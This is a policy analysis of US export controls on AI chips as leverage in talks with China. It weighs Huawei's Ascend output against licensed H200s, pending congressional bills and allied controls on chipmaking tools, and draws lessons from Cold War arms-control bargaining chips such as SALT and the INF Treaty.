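Washington has cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. These chips can be compared with Huawei's by total processing performance (TPP). The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 8,000 (1,000 × 8), roughly half the H200's 15,832. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s, which have the same TPP as H200s. This implies that each older 910C is worth nearly 0.8 of an H200. The table divides the output by chip and memory type, and adds a comparison by memory bandwidth, which is 4.8 terabytes a second for the H200. The figures are rounded.

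| Chip and its memory | Number in 2026 | H200 equivalents by TPP | H200 equivalents by bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR, slower memory | 750,000 | 380,000 | 250,000 |
| Ascend 910C, stockpiled or smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 340,000 | 290,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 | 200,000 |
| Ascend 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 | 70,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 880,000 | 800,000 |

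Measured by total processing performance, the 750,000 licensed H200s would equal 85 percent of Huawei's 2026 output, which is equivalent to 880,000 H200s. But nearly half of that output depends on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. The Ascend chips that combine high bandwidth with Chinese memory equal only 120,000 H200s, so Huawei would need about six years at the 2026 rate to match the licensed H200s with those chips alone.

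Bandwidth hardly changes the total, but it affects what each chip can do. The 950PR has a third of the H200's bandwidth. Huawei designed it for the first stage of inference, in which a model reads the user's request, because that stage needs a lot of calculation and less movement of data. It is much less suited to the second stage, in which the model writes its answer, while an H200 handles both.

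Software widens the gap because Nvidia's CUDA is much more mature than CANN, Huawei's equivalent, so developers get closer to the theoretical performance of Nvidia's chips. McGuire cites researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who found that a 910C performs 60 percent as well as an H100 in practice, compared with nearly 80 percent on paper. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, its 2026 output would match the performance of about 670,000 H200s, fewer than the ten companies may buy. This estimate may be too low because Huawei designed the Ascend 950 to be easier to program.

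The 750,000 H200s are therefore worth about a year of Huawei's production. Beijing has turned down most of them, so either it needs them less than one would expect from that figure or it has other reasons to refuse.

### Signs that the value is falling

McGuire thought in December 2025 that China's refusal of the weaker H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. Trump's approval of the H200 that month fitted this theory, but Beijing has refused the H200 too, which fits it less well. Beijing may be holding out for Nvidia's stronger Blackwell chips, but leaving 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong is a lot to give up for a better bargain. More probably, the Chinese government cares more than its internet companies do about protecting Huawei's market, so the officials who would have to offer something for American chips value them much less than a company like Alibaba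 does.

Chinese developers are also learning to work without Nvidia. Fudan's researchers note that DeepSeek's V4 models are compatible with several Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. This compatibility helps most with inference, because running a finished model on a chip is much easier than training one on it. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek had earlier tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but went back to Nvidia when even Huawei's engineers could not complete a training run.

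The delivery company Meituan says it has trained a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* asks whether this is technically plausible. The cluster would have enough raw computing power if each accelerator matched an Ascend 950, since it could then complete a frontier-sized run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations in about four months at full speed. Keeping 50,000 chips working together on immature software is harder. If Meituan managed that, it would be stronger evidence of independence from Nvidia than any market-share figure.

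Huawei's chips will also improve. McGuire wrote that its first accelerator stronger than the H200 would be the Ascend 960, due at the end of 2027. According to Peddie (2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*), Huawei has since brought the training version forward by nine months but admits that it cannot make enough chips to meet demand. If it keeps to the new date, it will have a chip stronger than the H200 early in 2027, though not in large numbers.

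Epoch AI calculates that, in an optimistic case, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. The same 750,000 H200s would then add only 4 to 6 percent to a year's production. The value of American chips to Beijing may not fall steadily, however. China could want them more in 2027 than it does now, because Huawei will have used up the foreign memory that goes into 430,000 of this year's chips and CXMT will still be expanding.

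### The American chips China uses abroad

Beijing could turn away the H200 partly because Chinese companies were using better American chips in other countries. Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip, performs 13,500 trillion 4-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 54,000, or 3.4 times that of the H200.

*Nvidia chip export loophole clouds US-China AI summit talks* (Pao, 2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of Aivres, a California-based subsidiary of the Chinese server maker Inspur. The US government put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 but left Aivres off it. Between April 2024 and February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, including more than $3 billion of computers with Blackwell chips. The newspaper found that these served Chinese customers such as ByteDance and Alibaba.

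Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, may have obtained chips illegally too. In July 2026 the White House's Michael Kratsios said the company had acquired servers with GB300s, which are also Blackwell chips, and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). The remarks quoted there include no technical evidence, and Kratsios speaks for a government that was under pressure to tighten the rules. But a week later, Chen's *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (2026) reported that the company was looking for more Blackwell chips to build a significantly larger model.

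The best evidence of what this access is worth comes from the companies that may now lose it. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months. It expects the gap to grow to a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had hoped to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the November remote-access rule could push it into 2027.

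These reports come from unnamed people, and a company facing new restrictions may exaggerate the harm to win relief or play it down to reassure investors. They also mix the effects of losing computing power with those of tighter limits on distillation. Z.ai was already late before the rule took effect, partly because American developers had become better at preventing distillation. Moonshot's estimate is more useful because it concerns only the loss of computing power. It suggests that a leading Chinese company could not quickly replace rented American chips with Huawei's.

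In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI described the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented. It predicted that developers would keep preferring Western chips for training for at least the next few years, though they could train on Chinese chips at a higher cost when they had to.

### What a three-month lag reveals

Chinese models stay close to the American frontier despite the shortage of chips. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long models with downloadable weights took to match earlier scores of the best closed ones. By that measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind on 3 December 2026. Using a different index, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed by four months on average since January.

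Moonshot appears to have had a good deal of access to American chips, so a lag of only three or four months is weak evidence that China can keep up without them. If Kratsios is right, the company used Blackwell chips and also distilled one of Anthropic's models to build Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. If so, Raschka's figure reflects what a Chinese company can do when it has American chips and can learn from American models. If losing overseas computing delayed a release by six months and American progress continued at the same pace, a model that would have been three months behind would be about nine months behind.

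The same comparison also shows that progress depends on more than chips. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly twice as far as Kimi, although Amazon can buy any chip Nvidia sells. Developers' skill and priorities also matter, and the strongest American developers keep their best models closed.

### Finished chips, remote access and tools

Permission to import H200s is losing value fastest, because Huawei's accelerators will improve while the H200 will not, and Beijing already rejects most of the H200s it could have. Nvidia's newest chips could give Washington leverage through the decade if it were willing to sell them. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's best chip performs about seven times as many operations as Huawei's, and that ratio will rise to about 17.5 next year. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect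 Huawei to remain around four years behind until 2030, even though its revised plans promise a sevenfold improvement over two generations.

Remote access should hold its value longer, because foreign data centres can replace old chips with new ones. The November rule has also made access scarcer, so Washington now has more to offer than it had in October, because it can relax the rule. Chinese companies would welcome that change more than Beijing would. Although renting does not bring American chips into Chinese data centres to compete with Huawei's, it sends money and sensitive work abroad and leaves developers dependent on a service that Washington can cut off.

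Foreign memory would help Chinese industry more directly. The version of the Ascend 950DT that Huawei is probably shipping in 2026 holds 96 gigabytes of HBM. That much memory would cost $1,440 at $15 a gigabyte, which Epoch AI uses as a very conservative price for smuggled memory, and it would complete an accelerator that might sell for around $20,000. China asked for HBM in 2025, but its need will become less urgent as CXMT expands. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese makers can supply to Huawei, and that this ratio will fall to 11 by 2028.

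Beijing probably wants chipmaking tools most. They would let SMIC make denser chips with fewer defects and help CXMT make more memory. But China can still legally import most of the machines that bond one layer of a chip to another, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own in March 2026, so permission to buy more would be worth little. Advanced lithography machines would be worth far more, since China has no substitute and may not have one this decade.

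Chinese purchases support this ranking. Besi, a leading maker of bonding machines, got about 27 percent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 percent by the fourth quarter. Chinese chipmakers were buying more foreign machines while their government was steering companies away from Nvidia. Beijing therefore seems to object to relying on foreign chips that compete with Huawei's, and much less to foreign equipment that helps China make its own.

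Tools would also be the most damaging concession for Washington, and not only for military reasons. A lithography machine that raised Chinese output would reduce what Beijing would offer for every later shipment of chips or memory. To trade several controls one after another, Washington would have to leave the tools until last.

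## What Congress and allies let a president offer

A US president can license the sale of finished chips to China on his own authority, but he needs the Dutch government's agreement to offer the most advanced lithography machines, which Beijing probably wants more. Congress may soon further limit what he can offer. In early December 2026 its leaders agreed to add three bills on chips and chipmaking tools to the annual defence bill. One of the three would forbid sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months.

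### What a president can do alone

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign trade, and Congress has delegated much of its control over exports to the president. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts four comprehensive laws since 1949 on goods with both civilian and military uses. The latest, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, is meant to restrict exports that could add significantly to another country's military potential, but it leaves officials to judge which exports those are. A president can therefore tell the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to grant licences, refuse them or change the standard for reviewing them, as Trump did with the H20 and H200.

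Courts rarely interfere with BIS's decisions. *Trump’s Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Dong 2026) explains that the Act exempts BIS from the usual judicial review of government agencies. Anyone who sues BIS must show that it broke a clear prohibition in the Act or violated the Constitution. Two earlier challengers to BIS's authority could not point to such a prohibition.

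Congress can take back the power over export controls that it has given the president. In the defence bill for 1999, it responded to fears about technology reaching China by reclassifying commercial satellites as defence articles, which moved control over their export from the Commerce Department to the stricter State Department. It did not restore the president's discretion until the defence bill for 2013, which still kept the ban on exports to China. A president who lost control over chips in the same way might wait as long before being able to offer them in talks again.

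### The legality of the revenue shares

The Act clearly prohibits charging for licences, stating that "no fee may be charged in connection with" the handling of a licence application. Several former officials told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the 15 percent share of H20 revenue appeared to break this rule, though a BIS official noted that the licences did not mention the payment. A September 2025 letter published by the Office of Rep. Linda Sánchez (2025), a Democrat, called the arrangement unlawful under both the Act and the Constitution.

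The administration collected its 25 percent on the H200 as an import tariff under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust the imports" of goods that threaten national security. The Supreme Court confirmed in February 2026 that Section 232 allows tariffs in general. But the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) questions whether this tariff adjusts imports. Trump exempted chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and government use, among others, so the tariff may fall only on chips bound for other countries. Those chips enter the United States mainly because BIS requires a laboratory there to test them.

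Defenders answer that the tariff could still apply to some chips that stay in the country, and that a company could avoid it by making its chips in America. This makes the tariff look less like a licence fee. But sending the chips through the United States creates a second problem, because the Constitution forbids any tax or duty on "Articles exported from any State". That clause might not cover the H20, which Nvidia could ship straight from Taiwan, but H200s leave for China from the United States. The Supreme Court allows the government to charge exporters for services it provides, but a charge based on the value of the goods is unlikely to qualify.

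Dong concludes that both charges are illegal. The Congressional Research Service is more cautious and notes that no court seems to have interpreted the fee rule. Dong has the better argument on the purpose of the charges, because Trump said of the H20 licences that he wanted Nvidia's chief executive "to pay us as a country something".

It is less clear that anyone will sue. Nvidia could lose its licences if it sued and won. Dong thinks that cloud providers, rival AI companies, American chip buyers and even states that tax Nvidia would have the right to sue, but the Congressional Research Service finds this uncertain. The Cato Institute, which also considers the 15 percent share unconstitutional, doubted that a challenge would come soon. Two Nvidia shareholders sued the company in January 2026, but they asked only to see its records. Nvidia has also stopped shipping H200s to China, so less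 money is at stake.

Exchanging chips for safety commitments would avoid most of this dispute, because the Act forbids fees and a Chinese promise to test dangerous models is not a fee. A president could also drop the 25 percent charge as a small concession to Beijing, which dislikes paying it.

### The bills in Congress

The first serious attempt to limit Trump's chip sales was the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, but Congress left it out of the final defence bill after the White House and Nvidia lobbied against it. Its Republican sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, says the January 2026 rule on the H200, which protects American orders, adopted the act's main principles.

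Three other bills are now much closer to becoming law: the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Legislators want them in the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the versions of the defence bill that the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed by October. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the leaders needed no further approvals after Scott's and could release the text within days. Both chambers must still pass the final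 bill, and Trump must sign it. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, and Congress overrode him.

**The AI OVERWATCH Act** would give Congress a say over chip sales like the one it has over arms sales. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Banks, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and four other senators introduced in April, sorts data-centre chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP). Khawam describes how the similar House version would treat them:

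- BIS must refuse every licence for the most powerful chips, which the Senate text defines as those with a TPP of 21,000 or more. This covers Blackwell chips such as the B300.
- BIS must also refuse newer chips, first marketed after 1 January 2026, if their TPP is 4,800 or more. A lower limit applies to densely built chips. Nvidia could therefore not design another weakened chip for China, as it did with the H20.
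- BIS may license older chips below 21,000, such as the H200, but only after notifying Congress and waiting at least 30 days. The wait is 60 days for notices sent in the summer.

The April text would also make officials certify that a sale will not harm the American lead over China in total installed computing power. Almost any large sale would shrink that lead, so officials could hardly certify one honestly. The text would also cancel all existing licences for these chips, including those of the ten or so Chinese companies cleared to buy H200s.

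Banks had softened the bill by July, when he got it into the Senate's defence bill. His statement, in WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), presents it as support for Trump's policy. The ban on the most advanced chips would last 18 months, and the certifications would cover American supply, existing limits on use and unauthorised remote access. The statement mentions neither the test of the American lead nor the cancellation of licences. Trump could sign this version more easily than the House bill. In January David Sacks, then his AI adviser, replied "Correct" to someone online who had called the House bill an assault on presidential authority.

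The review would restrain a president less than it seems. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Congress could stop a sale by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. The president could veto the resolution, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. If everyone voted, he would need only 34 senators or 146 representatives to sustain the veto. Khawam reports that members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions against arms sales in the past 50 years, and none has ultimately blocked a sale. The Congressional Research Service describes a House bill, H.R. 6875, that would instead ban a sale unless Congress passed a law approving it.

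Congress has more influence over arms sales before the formal notice than after it. The State Department usually consults the relevant committees in private and waits if a senior member objects. Khawam doubts that it would do the same for chips, because the administration opposes the bill's purpose. The administration also ignored an objection in February 2025 to $8 billion in arms sales to Israel.

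**The Chip Security Act**, which is aimed at smuggling, would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone to a forbidden destination. Under the House committee's version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the department could choose among methods such as location signals and "periodic" inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a buyer who knows when inspectors are coming can move the chips first. That is a fair criticism of inspections on a fixed schedule, but "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits. Nvidia has already said it will require many foreign companies that rent out its chips to install tracking software.

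Location checks could make it safer to release chips in stages, because Washington would know whether they stayed with the approved buyer. The checks would also give Beijing a new reason to refuse the chips, because a legally required tracker would look to Chinese regulators much like the backdoor they already suspected.

**The Remote Access Security Act** would extend export controls to the use of chips over a network. The 2018 Act covers the export and transfer of goods, which is probably why the November 2026 rule regulates shipments to data centres rather than the rental of computing power. The Remote Access Security Act is not one of the three bills joining the defence bill, but Faisal reports that the package includes language on remote access backed by Senator Dave McCormick. Depending on its final wording, that language could stop a president from offering China looser rules on rented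 chips.

### The Democratic majorities of January 2027

Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and they are unlikely to give Trump more freedom to sell chips. Warren, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, supports all three bills and summed up her position as "Don't send chips to China". *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her promise to fight in the next Congress to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". But she has shown no sign that she would consider allowing some chip sales to get China to accept limits on AI too.

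The bigger change will be that Democratic chairs run the investigations. They could demand documents on each chip licence and on any promises made to Beijing in return. At the December hearing, senators from both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The committee also authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

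The new majorities would still need Republican votes to override a veto. Their best opportunity may be the next defence bill. If Trump signs the current bill in December, the 18-month ban on Blackwell sales could end around June 2028, seven months before he leaves office. Congress could extend the ban before then.

### What Washington cannot offer without its allies

The Netherlands and Japan have their own export controls on chipmaking tools. The Dutch government has kept ASML's most advanced lithography machines out of China since 2019, and in September 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the next-best models. Japan imposed controls on 23 types of equipment in July 2023, including machines for cleaning wafers and depositing thin layers of material on them.

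American rules also cover foreign machines that contain more than a minimal amount of American content. Washington can therefore block many Dutch and Japanese sales, but it cannot approve them on behalf of either government. If a president promised Beijing an advanced ASML machine, the Dutch government would still have to grant the licence. High-bandwidth memory is simpler because Washington imposed that control itself and could lift it without asking South Korea, although Samsung and SK Hynix would decide whether to sell.

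Congress wants allies to further restrict chipmaking tools for China. The MATCH Act would limit the sale and servicing of tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own rules. Fudan University notes that a House committee had advanced it before the May 2026 summit. Faisal reports that negotiators have since weakened the servicing provision, so ASML would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned that work outright. ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

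The allies have reason to resent these demands when Washington is trading away its own rules. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a Democratic congressman, said the 15 percent deal showed allies that American security principles were "negotiable for the right fee", and a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare discussed how the deal could harm the coalition. A Dutch minister could fairly ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers after Washington licensed Nvidia to sell in China.

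So far, though, the damage to the coalition is mostly a prediction by American critics. The Dutch and Japanese governments have their own security concerns and may keep their controls whatever Washington does. Or, if Washington loosened its controls, they could quickly do the same so that their companies could win back sales. In that case, an American concession on tools would give China more than Washington intended.

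The table shows what a president could offer in early December 2026 and what would change if the defence bill became law in the form Faisal describes.

| Possible concession | Early December 2026 | Under the defence bill |
|---|---|---|
| H200 chips | BIS can license them case by case | Licences possible after certification and a 30-day review |
| Blackwell chips | President can change the policy | Banned for at least 18 months |
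| Looser remote access | BIS can soften the November rule | Depends on the final wording |
| High-bandwidth memory | President can lift the US control | No change reported |
| Advanced lithography machines | Need Dutch approval as well | Need Dutch approval, with tighter US limits |

### Why Beijing cannot count on relief

A president can promise to ease the controls but cannot guarantee they will stay eased. He can change his mind, his successor can reverse him, and Congress can pass a ban. A treaty would be more durable, but two-thirds of the Senate would have to approve it, and senators of both parties are sponsoring the new restrictions. Fudan's researchers write that China is unlikely to build critical computing centres on foreign supplies it sees as "unstable, uncontrollable or insecure".

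A president would find it just as hard to promise that no agency will tighten something else. In September 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of American promises to hold off on new measures, and later that month BIS issued its subsidiaries rule. BIS answers to the president, so he could in principle have prevented this, but only if someone had checked every planned rule against the negotiators' promises.

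Departments can also work against each other, so a Chinese buyer with a licence from one could still face restrictions from another. In 2026 the Commerce Department cleared Tencent to buy H200s while the Defense Department listed it as a Chinese military company.

Pressure to tighten export controls can come from events unrelated to whether China keeps its side of a bargain. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the November rule the first policy response to the scandal around Huang. Wang (2026), in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole*, says the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need extra safeguards. Senators are threatening Lutnick with a subpoena, so he has good reason to use that discretion strictly, regardless of what Trump tells Xi.

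### When tied hands help a negotiator

In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described international negotiation as a two-level game. Leaders bargain with each other at one level, and at the other each needs support at home from legislators, officials and interest groups. Putnam called the deals that could win enough support at home a country's "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

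He also distinguished two ways of breaking an agreement. In voluntary defection, a government breaks its word because it gains by doing so. In involuntary defection, a leader wants to keep a promise but cannot win the domestic approval it needs. Beijing has to worry about both kinds of defection by Washington, and it cannot always tell them apart. If Congress banned chips that Trump had promised, Chinese officials might suspect that he had not tried very hard to stop it.

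A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can also get a negotiator better terms, a point Putnam took from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Beijing would accept safety inspections in return for at least 200,000 chips a year and Congress would tolerate sales of up to 700,000. Any number in that range would work, but Beijing would push for 700,000. If Congress lowered its limit to 300,000, the president could truthfully say he had no more to give, and Beijing might settle for 300,000. A limit of 150,000 would prevent a deal because it is below Beijing's minimum.

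The tactic works only if the other side believes in the limit. In 2025 the White House and Nvidia defeated the GAIN AI Act, so Beijing had little reason to think Congress could stop Trump from selling chips. A ban passed by both parties would be much more convincing, but a review would add little, because a president needs only 34 senators to win it. Chinese officials may also refuse to accept Congress as an excuse. When legislators moved to put the three bills in the defence bill in July, the Chinese embassy acknowledged that it was a domestic matter but still called on "the US" to stop obstructing Chinese companies (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

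Putnam thought dictatorships were at a disadvantage here because their negotiators can less plausibly claim that opponents at home would block a deal. Beijing has partly made up for this by keeping out the H200. It can tell Washington that chips it does not want to import are not worth large concessions, though Xi could change that policy more easily than Trump could repeal a law.

Limits set by Congress help a president in negotiations only if he still has something to offer. The House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act allows no waiver for the most powerful chips, so he could not offer them even in exchange for an agreement that American inspectors could check. Congress could keep the ban but add an exception for such an agreement, much as it tied trade benefits for the Soviet Union to freer emigration in the Jackson–Vanik amendment of 1974. The president could then cite the law when refusing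 Beijing's other requests, and Beijing would know what it had to do to get the chips.

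## What Cold War bargaining chips achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. Over the next decade, American officials repeatedly asked Congress to pay for weapons that negotiators could offer to give up, but the United States seldom gave them up. *The bargaining chip theory*, a December 1982 Christian Science Monitor article by someone who had been involved in the talks, notes that supporters had at some point called almost every strategic weapon of those years a bargaining chip. The United States went on to deploy all of them in quantity except one missile defence system. That system was still the tactic's only clear success when Bresler and Gray (1977) studied it in *The bargaining chip and SALT*. Einhorn (1985) returned to the subject in *Negotiating from strength*, and a second clear success came two years later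 with a treaty on missiles in Europe.

The table covers five weapons and two cases from trade and technology.

| Case | Built or withheld | Asked of Moscow | Obtained | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard, 1969–72 | Defences around American missile bases | Limits on missile defences and offensive missiles | The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and a five-year freeze on missile launchers | A system Congress barely supported |
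| Multiple warheads, 1969–74 | Missiles that could each hit several targets | Inspections Moscow was bound to refuse | A lead of four or five years | Soviet multiple warheads that threatened American missiles |
| Cruise missile, 1973–79 | Small, low-flying, long-range missiles | Limits on a Soviet bomber | No lasting trade | A possible agreement in 1976 |
| Missiles in Europe, 1979–87 | Pershing II and ground-launched cruise missiles | Removal of Soviet SS-20 missiles | A ban on both sides' missiles | 846 American missiles, mass protests and over a year without talks |
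| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983–86 | Research on defences, some of them in space | Deep cuts with no new limits on the research | No deal at Reykjavik | Delay to the cuts |
| Trade benefits, 1972–75 | Normal tariffs and government-backed credit | Freer emigration | A Soviet refusal | The trade agreement |
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Technology with military uses | No fixed concession | Slower Soviet progress | Lost sales and quarrels with allies |

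### The missile defence that Washington traded

In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union give up defences against long-range missiles. The Soviet Union, which was building such a defence around Moscow, refused. Richard Nixon then announced an American system, Safeguard, with 12 planned sites, some to protect missile bases. In August 1969 Safeguard survived in the Senate only because Vice President Spiro Agnew broke a tie.

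*The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* (Burr, 2001) uses declassified records to show how clumsily the White House then used its bargaining chip. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to let each country defend only its capital. Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, seem to have expected a refusal, which would have helped them get more money from Congress. The Soviets showed interest at once and confirmed their acceptance that August. Their acceptance was awkward because the United States was building its sites around missile fields in North Dakota and Montana and had none in Washington.

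In March 1971 the Americans proposed four missile-defence sites for themselves and one for the Soviets, who thought the idea absurd. The Americans then reduced their demand to three sites, and later to two. Kissinger admitted in private that he had "no military rationale for the missile sites". His staff estimated that, against the worst Soviet threat expected in 1979, four sites would save only about ten more missiles than no defence. The 1972 treaty allowed each country two small sites. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one, and the United States soon closed its site.

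Historians disagree about how much Safeguard contributed. In *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip* (2025), David Cooper, a former Pentagon arms control official, argues that American weapons programmes helped to change Soviet minds. He points out that Moscow rejected limits in 1967, when the United States had no system under way, but signed a treaty five years later. Woolf (2020), in *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*, argues that Soviet leaders could see how little support Safeguard had in Congress, and may have wanted limits because of their own doubts about cost and technology. Evidence for those doubts includes an August 1970 report by CIA analysts that Moscow had scaled back its own defences, probably because it realised that an attacker could overwhelm them. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, also concludes that the Soviets had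 already decided against a race in missile defences.

The quick Soviet acceptance in 1970 supports Woolf, because a government that needed persuading would have haggled. Safeguard may still have helped make Moscow willing to accept. It also helped Kissinger get Soviet negotiators to agree in May 1971 to negotiate a freeze on offensive missiles at the same time as missile defences, which they would have preferred to settle first.

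Neither side gave up much. American officials conceded in their notes, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), that Congress would not have funded the full Safeguard system "under any circumstances". Hayes writes in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race* (1974) that the Soviets accepted a freeze on the number of their missiles when they apparently wanted to test a new generation instead of building more of the old one.

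### Two weapons that became too valuable to trade

The freeze did not cover multiple warheads, known as MIRVs, which let one missile attack several targets. The United States began testing them in August 1968. The following year Gerard Smith, who led the American delegation, proposed that both countries stop where they were, with no MIRVs, no missile defences and no more launchers.

Timing mattered because a ban on MIRVs was easier to verify before they had been fully tested. Satellites and radar could detect test flights, so each side could check a ban on testing. Once a country had finished testing, only an inspector at the launcher could tell how many warheads a missile carried, and Moscow refused such inspections. *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (Kieninger 2016) describes how Nixon forbade Smith to present his plan. When the White House proposed a MIRV ban in 1970,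 it demanded on-site inspections so that the Soviets would reject it.

Nixon and Kissinger counted on American technology to keep them ahead. In 1972, by the White House's count, the United States had about 5,900 warheads on its long-range missiles, compared with the Soviet Union's 3,700. Moscow began to deploy MIRVs in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles, which were larger than the American ones and could carry more. Smith's agency had warned in 1969 that 400 of these missiles with eight warheads each could send 3,200 warheads against the American missile fields. *Reflections the SALT Process* includes an estimate that each country had added some 3,000 warheads since 1972. Kissinger said in December 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

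Nobody knows whether Moscow would have accepted a ban on MIRVs that left it behind in a technology the Americans had already begun to test. But in *Salt I* (1978), Raymond Garthoff, who had been the American delegation's executive secretary, considers the failure to restrain offensive weapons, above all MIRVs, the main shortcoming of the 1972 agreements. He also thought that pursuing bargaining chips could itself hinder arms control.

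Hayes explains that an opponent will make concessions only to stop a weapon it believes the other side will build, so the government has to fund the programme steadily and argue for it in public. This convinces officers, companies and scholars that the country needs the weapon. By the time negotiators want to trade it away, they face a lobby that their own government helped to create.

The cruise missile followed this pattern. In 1973 Kissinger urged the Pentagon to keep developing a long-range version, partly as a bargaining chip for the next round of SALT. The armed services had shown limited interest, but they soon found uses for it on bombers, ships and submarines. When Kissinger tried in early 1976 to trade limits on cruise missiles for limits on a Soviet bomber, the Pentagon objected, and President Gerald Ford, in an election year, did not pursue the deal. The SALT II treaty of 1979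 restricted some cruise missiles for less than three years, and the Senate never approved it. By late 1982 the United States planned to buy more than 8,500 cruise missiles.

### The missiles in Europe

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union deployed the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit Western Europe but not the United States. NATO had nothing comparable on land. In December 1979 it announced that it would deploy 108 American Pershing II missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles starting in 1983, and that the United States would meanwhile negotiate limits on such weapons. NATO called this its dual-track decision. Soviet leaders therefore knew from the start which missiles were coming, when they would arrive and what kind of agreement might change the plan.

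In November 1981 President Ronald Reagan offered to cancel the deployment if Moscow scrapped all its missiles of this type. Moscow refused, and it walked out of the talks when the first American missiles arrived in November 1983. The talks resumed in March 1985, and in December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, according to Brookings (2016). By Woolf's count, 846 of them were American, so the Soviet Union gave up more than two missiles for every American one. It also accepted inspectors on its territory.

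Historians still argue about why Moscow agreed. George H. W. Bush claimed in 1992 that "peace through strength" had worked, and some historians, such as John Lewis Gaddis, have taken a similar view. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, notes that Gorbachev and his advisers denied being overawed by American power. Bush and the Soviet leaders both had reason to remember events in a flattering way.

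Cooper's best evidence is that the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed to new talks in January 1985, two months before Gorbachev took power. American officials whom Cooper interviewed believed that Moscow had returned to talks because it had failed to stop the deployment or split NATO. Woolf points out that before Gorbachev the missiles had led the Soviets to walk out, and doubts that the missiles would have been enough without a change of leader.

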